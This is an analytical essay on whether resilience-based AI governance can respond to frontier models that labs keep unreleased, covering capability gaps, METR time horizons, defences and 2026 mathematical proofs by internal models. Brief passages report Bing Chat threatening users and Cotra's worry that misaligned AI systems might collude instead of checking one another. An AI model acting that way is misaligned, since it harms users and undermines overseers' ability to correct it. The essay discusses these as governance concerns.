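# Can resilience-based AI governance respond to capability gains that never reach the market?

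## What is resilience-based governance, and what does it mean for a model to stay unreleased?

Under resilience-based governance, governments let people use a new technology while they watch for harm, correct what goes wrong and strengthen society's defences against larger shocks. Gradualists, who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to change society over years or decades, favour this approach because they would rather adapt to the changes than restrict development in advance. The approach depends on evidence, much of which comes from products already in use, in the form of incident reports, user complaints and studies of AI at work.

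Suppose a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) finishes a model in January and doesn't sell access to it. Its engineers use the model all spring, partly to build the next one. A regulator that relies on released products for information has no customers to survey or incidents to count, and may not know the model exists. Whether resilience-based governance can respond depends on what it requires governments to do and on exactly what a developer withholds when it keeps a model unreleased.

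### Four ways to govern a new technology

Gradualists borrow their scheme from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017), who in *Resilience* sorted the ways of governing an emerging technology by whether the authority acts before or after harm and whether it leans towards permitting or prohibiting the technology.

Risk analysis acts before harm and tends to be permissive. An agency uses scientific data to estimate how dangerous a product is, then reduces the danger to an acceptable level. Marchant and Stevens's example is a new chemical, which toxicologists can test on cells and animals before anyone sells it. Precaution also acts before harm, but it holds the technology back until someone has shown it to be safe. Their example is research that makes a flu virus more contagious, where a single escape could be catastrophic and irreversible. Liability acts after harm, when a court makes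 the responsible party pay, as it might after a self-driving car crashes. Resilience also acts after harm, but it is permissive. People go ahead with the technology, and the authority prepares to notice trouble early and contain it.

Resilience measures respond after harm, but the authority has to set up its monitoring, spare capacity and off-switches in advance, because nobody can improvise a back-up system in the middle of an emergency. Most of these measures are used only when something fails. Software companies do something similar on a smaller scale when they release a test version that they know contains bugs and ask users to report them. One of the tools on Marchant and Stevens' list is post-market monitoring, which works only for products that have reached the market. Drug regulators use it to look for side effects in medicines already on sale.

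Marchant and Stevens chose AI as their example of a technology to govern mainly through resilience. They argued that fears of a superintelligence that destroys humanity were "diffuse and distant" and did not justify giving up the benefits, though governments should watch for real dangers and build in kill switches. They were judging AI as it stood in 2017, and they thought the case for precaution much stronger where the likely risks are serious and irreversible. Someone who thinks today's frontier models resemble the altered flu virus more than the buggy software can therefore accept their whole scheme and still classify AI differently.

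### Why gradualists choose resilience for AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor classify AI as Marchant and Stevens did, but give fuller reasons. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. It argues that AI may transform society, but slowly, and that people can stay in control of it.

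Narayanan and Kapoor's case starts from the claim that nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can price car accidents from the many that have already happened, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules of the game. An AI catastrophe has no comparable set of past events and no precise model, so risk analysis has little to draw on except forecasters' personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Precaution faces the same ignorance and also a political objection. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to build a model limits that freedom, whereas paying for better defences does not. Liability fares somewhat better, although victims may be unable to prove what caused their injury, and the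 fear of lawsuits may hold back useful work.

These arguments rest on a claim that Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". Before a new capability affects society, someone has to build a product, customers have to adopt it and organisations have to change how they work. Policymakers can intervene at each of these steps. Narayanan and Kapoor extend the claim even to AI systems that improve themselves, arguing that many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the systems.

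Narayanan and Kapoor start from Marchant and Stevens's simplest definition of resilience, "the capacity of a system to deal with harm", and widen it to cover shocks that do no damage in themselves, such as attackers suddenly gaining a new ability, a company publishing a powerful model for anyone to download, or a thief copying a model that its developer meant to keep. Resilience in this wider sense lowers the chance that such a shock leads to harm and limits any harm that follows. With recovery included, as Marchant and Stevens insist, resilience is the capacity of a society or system to withstand harm, recover from it and adapt.

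The 2025 essay sorts the practical measures into four groups.

- Measures that strengthen society in general, such as support for a free press, which help against many shocks besides AI.
- Measures that give governments and researchers the means to act later, such as more technical expertise in government or transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems.
- Defences that are useful whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report adverse events.
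- Measures that spread AI and the control of it more widely, such as the open release of models.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies and hope that people with very different expectations of AI can agree on them. They concede that the fourth is risky. Open release promotes resilience if AI is a normal technology, but it could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course. The rules most relevant to unreleased models, which cover transparency, reporting and whistleblowers, all belong to the "no regret" groups.

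### The contrast with nonproliferation

The main alternative to resilience is nonproliferation, which means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Its tools include export controls on chips, licences for building or distributing models, and bans on open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that nonproliferation has an obvious appeal to someone who expects superintelligence, because a government can watch every company that holds dangerous systems if there are only a handful of them.

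Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that restricting access to capable models can last, because the knowledge needed to build them is already widespread and training costs keep falling. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a requirement that is hard to get around. AI has no such physical bottleneck, they wrote in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They put the gap between frontier models and publicly available ones at a few months at most, so restriction could delay wider access by roughly that long. They also think restriction makes society brittle. When many applications rely on one model, a flaw in that model exposes all of them, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

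Resilience relies on defences in many places. Against a biological attack, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used a chatbot. In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan point to cybersecurity, where nobody stopped the early internet worms by restricting computers. Companies paid outsiders to report bugs, hardened their browsers and operating systems, and learned to install fixes faster. They also used automated programs that search for vulnerabilities far faster than a person can. Attackers could use those programs too, but defenders had deeper access to the systems being tested. This process was not painless, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limits on access might help in the short run. But they go too far in saying that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. That is true of safer hospitals and better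 DNA screening, but a developer that has to publish information and report incidents must spend staff time on it and may have to reveal secrets.

An unreleased model does not fit neatly under either nonproliferation or resilience. Access to it is as limited as nonproliferation advocates could want, but the developer, not a government, limited it for its own reasons and can reverse that decision.

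### From training run to open weights

Regulators need a finer distinction than "released" or "unreleased", because access to a model widens in steps. The table lists six stages and what people can observe at each. A model can stop at any stage, and some models skip one.

| Stage | What happens | Who can observe what |
|---|---|---|
| In training | The developer is still adjusting the weights | Staff see test scores and can log the model's behaviour; outsiders see at most a busy data centre |
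| Trained | Training has ended, and the developer tests or stores the model | Staff with access see the results; outsiders see what the developer discloses |
| Internally deployed | Employees use the model in their work, which may include building later models | The developer sees the model's abilities, its failures and its effect on the company's output; outsiders depend on company reports, on employees who speak up and on assessors whom the company admits |
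| Open to selected partners | A few outside organisations use the model | Partners see how it performs on their own problems, and may or may not be free to say so |
| Publicly released | Anyone can use it through an app or a programming interface | Users, researchers and journalists can test it, and incidents can come to light; the developer still holds the usage records |
| Published as open weights | Anyone can download the model and run it | Researchers can study and alter the model itself; nobody, its developer included, sees all the uses |

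An unreleased model is a trained model that the public cannot use. It may be in storage, in use only by employees, or in use by employees and a few partners.

These boundaries are less clear in practice. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, describes safeguards for a model called Astra, including a compulsory test of its alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) before "broader internal deployment". The word "broader" suggests that some employees could use Astra before it passed. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models that use software tools during training. Such models can act on other systems before they are finished.

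Internal deployment is also hard to place in Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between developing AI and deploying it, because an engineer who uses one model to build another is doing both at once.

Outsiders know about this stage mostly from what the developer chooses to disclose. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, contains charts that mark "internal access" to its Claude Mythos Preview model separately from the model's later release. It also reports a March poll in which 130 research staff estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median estimate was about four times as much, which Anthropic thought was somewhat too high. Anthropic mentions no rule that required it to publish this figure, which a customer survey could not have produced.

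When a company discloses less about its unreleased models, outsiders guess. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked at a published chart showing that AI spending per researcher stayed roughly level into July, then rose almost fourfold by late August. His "best guess" was that employees had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. That inference is reasonable, but heavier use of an older model would produce the same increase.

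A developer can also invite an outside assessor to study its work. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR received a high level of access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but the public did not see most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster.

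Models further down the table are not more visible in every way. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that open models, whose weights are published, make research on risks easier, while proprietary models may make it easier to monitor how people use them.

### Measuring the gap, and the loop that could widen it

The internal-public gap is the distance between a developer's best internal model and the best model the public can use. It can be expressed in months or in capability. The usual measure of capability is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of about five hours. It succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a human engineer around that long. This does not mean that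 the model worked for five hours, or that it could replace an engineer for that long.

The measure is also imprecise. The estimate for the next version, Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test contained few tasks that long. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

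Even so, the trend is steep. Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of 12 hours two years later. Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that capabilities were still improving rapidly in November 2026 and becoming harder to measure. These results are for public models, so they measure only one side of the gap between internal and public capabilities.

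People who expect that gap to matter most often cite recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician Irving John Good reasoned that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Developers now use the term more narrowly. Anthropic uses it to mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and Lehane speaks of systems that independently drive the development of one generation after another. Both companies said in 2026 that this had not happened, but that AI was already speeding up parts of their research.

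In a September 2026 note, Narayanan distinguished six things that people conflate: handing a task to AI, automating the task, automating a whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. He argued that none of them amounts to the next. He expects people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks, and he welcomes the resulting bottleneck because it keeps them in a position to oversee the rest. Self-improvement becomes "full" when no human takes part in the loop or understands it.

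Narayanan considers this closed loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a developer uses. He also treats it as a limit on his own theory. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers, he argued that the normal-technology framework is correct unless and until a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement arrives.

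## How does a resilience approach depend on seeing capabilities and harms in public?

A government that accepted Narayanan's exception would have to notice a discontinuity before changing course. It would also have to notice ordinary dangers, because resilience is a loop that begins when someone observes a new capability, often after it has done some harm. Investigators then work out the cause, an institution decides what to do, and people build a defence and spread it to those who need it.

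Narayanan and Kapoor give an example from finance in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In the Flash Crash of 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers, which halt a market when prices fall too fast. Because prices were public, anyone could see that something had gone wrong without inspecting the private firms' trading programs.

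### From capability to defence

A model may have a capability for some time before anyone, even the company that trained it, tests for it. After release, outsiders can run their own tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers public models, and its estimates depend on continued access to them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models METR had measured before, partly because the public could no longer use some of the others.

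Researchers can also study the people who use a model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly given either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight. This was a pilot on a single task, but the design is sound. A developer could repeat it on its own staff with an unreleased model, then decide whether to publish the result. An outside researcher could run the trial only if the developer provided access to the model.

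Users also find faults that developers never thought to look for. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, a search assistant, produced aggressive messages and threats in long conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that the developers had not expected anyone to go beyond a handful of exchanges. Engineers may use an unreleased model heavily, but they won't try everything that millions of customers would.

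Incident records are incomplete even for released models. The AI Incident Database, a public list of AI failures, takes its entries from news reports, so it misses failures that journalists didn't hear about or chose not to cover. An unreleased model would appear there only through a leak, a company announcement or an accident that affected people outside the company.

Finding the cause of a fault is often harder than noticing it. The health-software company Epic supplied hospitals with a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so it relied partly on the diagnosis it was meant to predict. The public also saw Bing Chat's faults but never learned what caused them. Casper, Krueger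 and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, complain that Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the decisions that led to it. Release therefore gives outsiders evidence to investigate, but doesn't guarantee that they will find the cause.

Open-weight models are a partial substitute for access to unreleased ones. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that open-weight models trail the frontier by only months. If an unreleased model and an open one share a weakness, researchers can study it in the open one. But they can't use the open model to study an ability that only the unreleased model has, and such abilities are the most likely source of surprises.

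An institution that has to justify its decision wants evidence that other people can check. Critics can rerun tests on a public model. If the model is unreleased, the institution has to rely on the developer's account, perhaps an employee's, or the findings of an assessor who may have to leave out the best evidence, as METR did after its work at Anthropic. Regulators can act on confidential evidence but may struggle to persuade a legislature with it.

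Building and spreading the defence involves the most people. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to fund the work, coordinate their agencies and pass information quickly to schools, hospitals and power grids that can't defend themselves well. They admit that the US federal government isn't known for doing this competently. Much of the work could start before release if the developer described what its model could do. But defenders usually need to use the model to test whether a defence holds against it, so they depend on the developer to give them access as partners.

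### Defences that work without a signal about AI

Some defences help even when nobody has noticed a new AI capability. The DNA screening that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend is one, because a biological attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information. Installing software patches promptly closes the same security holes to human and AI attackers. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can recover from ransomware without knowing who or what wrote it.

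These measures work about equally well whether the dangerous model is on sale or kept inside a laboratory. They are a gradualist's best answer to the problem of unreleased models, and they don't depend on any developer's goodwill.

Other measures need a signal about AI in particular. Governments can't order a developer to correct a fault known only to that developer, or warn banks about a new kind of fraud before learning that a model makes it possible. They also need to know whether AI is helping attackers more than defenders. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, Narayanan said that if rising capabilities shifted the balance in cybersecurity towards attackers, that would be a reason to consider applying the brakes. To track the balance, he recommended contests like the Cyber Grand Challenge, which the US military research agency DARPA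 ran for two years, until 2016. Automated systems attacked and defended computers against one another, so the defences had to work in seconds. As far as he knew, nobody had repeated it. A new contest would include an unreleased model only if its developer entered it.

The two groups of measures overlap more than the examples suggest. A software maker that takes a month to issue a fix is reasonably safe if attackers need two months to find the flaw, but badly exposed if a model can find it in an afternoon. The company can set up a patching process without a signal about AI, but it needs one to know how fast the process must be. DNA screening has a similar problem if it works from a list of known pathogens and a model learns to design harmful sequences that aren't on the list.

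Signals also matter because they can affect funding. Kapoor and Narayanan describe government investment in resilience as underwhelming so far, and Narayanan told Cotra that the world was in a "terrible position" on pandemics even without AI. He hoped that the urgency AI adds might end policymakers' complacency, but that depends on their being able to see the urgency. A hospital's backups work without a warning about AI, but the hospital may not get the money for them until something frightens the people who control its budget.

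### An illustration of what a gap does

A simple calculation shows how quickly an unreleased model could pull ahead. Let *g* be the internal-public gap in months and *d* the number of months in which capability doubles. The internal model then leads the public one by a factor of

2^(*g*/*d*).

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon for a public model had been about an hour in March 2025, and it had since reached as much as 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The table uses their doubling time as a value for *d*, alongside three earlier values from *Time Horizon 1.1*, and applies each to three possible gaps.

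| Doubling time | 3-month gap | 6-month gap | 12-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 89 days (January 2026, models since 2024) | 2.0 | 4.1 | 17 |
| 131 days (January 2026, models since 2023) | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| 196 days (January 2026, models since 2019) | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.6 |

If the best public model has a horizon of 27 hours and its developer is six months ahead internally, the unreleased model's horizon would be about 86 hours, or roughly two working weeks. The six-month lead is hypothetical.

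The calculation assumes that private progress continues at the pace of public progress. If an unreleased model speeds up its developer's research, the lead would be larger. The doubling time is also an estimate. For models since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131 when METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, and METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 longest tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those human times included, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A change of that size would put the lead from a 12-month gap between 8 and 13.

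The horizons themselves changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent. This matters less for the illustration, because the lead is a ratio, and an error that inflates every horizon by the same percentage cancels out. It does affect forecasts of the horizons themselves. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and by March she thought that far too low. The November figure of 27 hours comes from different tasks, but it suggests her first forecast may have been about right. She had the advantage of public models and public test results throughout.

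A tenfold lead does not mean that a model is ten times as useful or as dangerous, because, as Fithian found, equal multiples can hide very different gains in difficulty. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a larger objection, using data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. He compared time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time. Estimates that extend METR's trend were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on real work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's real-world horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. On that evidence, *d* should be longer for everyday research, and the lead smaller. Naam could make this argument only because the two companies had disclosed their internal data.

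Software tasks are also where AI has improved fastest. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. But newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year, so models may be improving at judgement in a way that is hard to express as a doubling time.

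### When the defence starts

The same gap also affects how long a danger lasts without a defence. Suppose a capability appears inside a developer on a single day and defenders need *R* months to build a defence. If they start when the developer releases the model, *g* months after the capability appeared, they finish after *g* + *R* months. If they start when the developer reports the capability, after *r* months, they finish after *r* + *R* months.

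When the danger begins depends on whether it comes from inside the company or from the public. An internal danger, such as theft of the model, exists from the first day, while misuse by customers can begin only at release. In the table, the defence takes nine months to build and the report comes after one month.

| Time without a defence | Formula | 6-month gap | 12-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal danger, work starts at release | *g* + *R* | 15 months | 21 months |
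| Internal danger, work starts on a report | *r* + *R* | 10 months | 10 months |
| Public misuse, work starts at release | *R* | 9 months | 9 months |
| Public misuse, work starts on a report | *r* + *R* − *g*, or zero if negative | 4 months | 0 months |

Defenders can't prepare during a gap they don't know about, so the public faces nine months of exposure whether the developer held the model back for six months or twelve. Disclosing the gap gives defenders a head start, and if it lasts 12 months, they finish preparing two months before release. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a version of this point when they say that testing before deployment, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare for new capabilities.

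The head start would be smaller in practice. Defenders can use it only if the report is specific enough to act on and they can either work without the model or get access to it. It would also shrink if another company released the same capability sooner. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, frontier capability on METR's tasks grows almost sixfold during the nine months of building, so defenders may finish a good defence against a model that is already obsolete.

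Early reports help most when defenders can move quickly. If a defence takes three years, as rebuilding a hospital system's computers might, a report five months before release cuts public exposure only from 36 months to 31. For slow defences, governments must start before they have any signal about a particular model, which again raises the question of how much evidence they should require.

### How much evidence should a government wait for?

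Casper and colleagues argue that governments can wait too long to act because the available evidence leaves out certain risks. Companies disclose selectively, some harms are harder to measure than others, and industry funds much of the research. Past success can also lead people to overlook risks. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions led engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth ended in disaster. Selective disclosure is worst for an unreleased model, since the public record may contain nothing about it.

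They also distrust the demand for evidence itself, which industries have used to delay action. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is fair as a warning, but it draws on cases in which the danger proved real, so it can't show how often early action would have been a mistake. Kapoor and Narayanan give examples on the other side, such as encryption software. The US government restricted its export for fear that criminals would use it, then relented, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

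Casper and colleagues more usefully distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, while process regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone a label, because the label is how people get the evidence. They propose 15 process measures, including a duty to register frontier models with a government body whether or not the developer plans to deploy them externally. Registration would at least let a regulator know that an unreleased model exists.

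They call the burden of such registration practically negligible, just some unnecessary paperwork. That seems right for a register that lists only names and sizes. It becomes less convincing as the register requires details more useful to regulators, because those details may also help competitors.

Casper and colleagues count Narayanan and Kapoor among those who want evidence before action. That is true of restrictions, but the two sides have similar views on process. The 2025 essay calls for "evidence-seeking policies", which are mainly meant to produce information for later decisions, and says governments should consider how any AI policy affects their ability to gather evidence. Neither side thinks a government should wait for a disaster before asking developers what they are doing.

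People still disagree about whether warnings will come in time. Narayanan told Cotra that he expects dangers to grow continuously, partly by default and partly because people can choose policies that keep them continuous. If weak models spread first, he argues, society develops an "immune system" against small versions of a problem. If no early warning comes, he thinks the most likely reason is that people weren't measuring the right things. He said anyone who wants governments to intervene should propose a continuous measure tied to the real world. Without one, he said, the argument for intervention has the same structure as a call for costly preparations in case aliens land tomorrow.

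Cotra wasn't sure that defenders would keep up even with practice, since misaligned AI systems might cooperate with one another instead of keeping each other in check. Unreleased models add a simpler difficulty, because customers get no weaker versions to practise on. If capability doubles every 3.6 months and a developer releases nothing for a year, its customers then get a tenfold jump in a day, even though its engineers saw smooth progress. Other companies' releases would make the jump smaller if those companies were close behind.

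For this case, Cotra proposed letting outsiders see a company's internal productivity trials, usage logs and staff surveys, and watch for AI systems that take on a team leader's work, make purchasing decisions or move large sums of money. She doubted that anyone would get such access. Narayanan replied that this kind of evidence would substantially change his views, and he strongly supported the idea as "a way to achieve continuity". He noted that it would restrict companies, but much less than stopping the spread of open models would restrict everyone else.

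His requirement for a continuous measure therefore doesn't limit resilience to products on sale. A measurement taken inside a company would meet this requirement, as long as someone outside the company sees the result and can act on it.

Cotra and Narayanan still disagreed about what to do if the first measurement is already alarming. Cotra imagined a randomised trial in which high-school students learn to make smallpox with an AI's help and get around the checks on buying DNA. Narayanan hoped that earlier tests would have shown the danger approaching, and he preferred better screening to a pause in AI development, which he thought one of the least effective responses. When Cotra pressed him, he accepted that some version of a pause could be justified if the evidence were compelling and the pause would keep the capability from attackers. A pause can't do that when open models are close to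 the frontier, but it is much easier when only an unreleased model has the capability, because attackers can't yet get it anywhere else.

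## How far ahead of public models are the models that laboratories keep to themselves?

How long such a pause could usefully last depends on how far the unreleased model is ahead of any model the public can use. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan described the lead as "at most a few months, not years". Over the following months, OpenAI and Anthropic published mathematics from models that nobody else could use, and people familiar with both companies' internal debates described such models to a reporter.

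Some of this evidence is a demonstration that outsiders can check. The rest consists of developers' statements about their own models, anonymous testimony and outsiders' estimates.

### Mathematics from unreleased models

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians had wondered whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with its speed growing without limit in finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof, found by an internal model, that it can.

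OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives unusually exact dates. On 28 August, the company began training the model that produced the proof. It set the model to work on 1 September and had the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after launching the first agents, which were copies of the model that could run code and send one another messages. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, as Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". By then, OpenAI had spent six days training the Navier–Stokes model, which it describes as "significantly more capable".

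On 6 October OpenAI published many more results. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an internal frontier model and links to the Navier–Stokes announcement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, put the number of papers at 722. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, and the average one took as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which anyone can buy.

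Anthropic's results concern the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the prime numbers. It holds that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of them do. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reports that an "unreleased research version of Claude" raised that figure to 67.2 per cent in August. The company didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the problem as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

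On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the whole hypothesis. He had found the proof with Claude, and the Axios reporter Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, described the model as another unreleased "research" version.

### What outsiders can learn from a checked proof

The proof took up more than 250,000 pages, as Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, so Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

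Volunteers certified the result within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they checked that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves this statement rather than a subtly different one, and that the proof is valid. They ran several independently written checkers on an inert copy so that malicious code in the original could not interfere. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, run on his university's computers, and provides scripts that let anyone repeat it.

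None of these people needed access to the model or had to trust Anthropic, which is rare for a claim about an unreleased model. The proof shows that the model, with some amount of computing power and human help, could prove a theorem that no one had managed to prove since 1859. This gives a lower bound on what the model can do.

It is harder to say how much credit the model deserves, because Lean checks the proof but can't show who came up with it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* account of Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. Readers of the proof might eventually recognise which ideas are Alpöge's, but nobody has yet written a full explanation of the proof that people can follow. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide still leaves thirteen steps unproved outside Lean.

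The August result is much less famous, but it is better evidence of what the model can do alone. Jarred Sumner, the employee who prompted Claude, isn't a mathematician, and after setting the challenge he mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". Claude's first 650 ideas all failed. On the second attempt, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and found the improved bound.

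Computing power and human help also make the lead hard to judge. The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and the effort used roughly 130 billion tokens (the word fragments in which models write), about 4,000 times as many as Claude used in August. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups, passed the most useful ideas between groups, and moved agents over from other problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising. To measure how much better the internal model was, OpenAI would have had to give GPT-6 Astra the same help and budget, and its account of the work includes no such comparison.

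The October results are more informative on this point because a single prompt and a few hours of computing leave little room for human help. OpenAI also published figures on how many problems the model attempted, so readers can judge how often it failed.

OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra, the model it was releasing, to put the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, which took another 17 hours. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The theorem stands either way, but some of the mathematics in the Lean version may therefore be Astra's work, which would make the internal model's lead look a little smaller.

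Experts using released models had also got close. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems for almost a year. They used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, and had their breakthrough on 15 August. They showed that a fluid without viscosity can break down when an outside force acts on it. OpenAI's internal model settled the version without the force, using nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours. The difference in time is an unreliable measure of the internal model's lead, because OpenAI can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. It says its researchers and agents didn't see the pair's work before it was public.

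A proof doesn't show how well a model handles work that a computer can't mark, or how long the developer has had the ability. Alpöge wrote that the timing of his announcement was constrained, and that he had discussed the constraint with Anthropic's leadership. He called the timing "horrible" but said he couldn't live with waiting longer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026). The public learned of the proof when he and the company were ready, which may have been well after the model could produce it.

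### What insiders told Axios

The testimony that Mills published on 24 November covers more than the proofs do. More than two dozen sources told her that the two companies have unreleased models "far more powerful than what they've already released publicly". They described rapid advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research. They also said that many employees no longer believed the companies could release the strongest models safely.

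Two dozen sources is a large number for a story like this, but colleagues at two companies may be passing on the same few impressions. Mills describes the sources as familiar with the internal debates, which doesn't mean they have tested the models. The phrase "far more powerful" comes without a score, a date or a named public model for comparison. Some of the sources also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which gave them a motive to stress the danger.

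In the replies Mills reports, the companies don't dispute that such models exist. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". According to the investigation, though, the internal models have not reached the point of surpassing human intellect in virtually every field.

Together, the testimony and the proofs make it very likely that Anthropic and OpenAI have models ahead of their public ones, and not only in mathematics. The testimony can't show how far ahead. METR's October study of Anthropic doesn't settle that either, because it was about the speed of research. Mills's sources and the dated cases all concern these two companies, so the size of any gap at Google remains an open question.

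### How long the public has waited

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a company widening access in steps. The company's research staff had access to it by March 2026, when they answered the poll about their output. By June, when Anthropic described the model, METR had found that it could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. Project Glasswing, a security effort, had also used it to find more than ten thousand serious software flaws within weeks.

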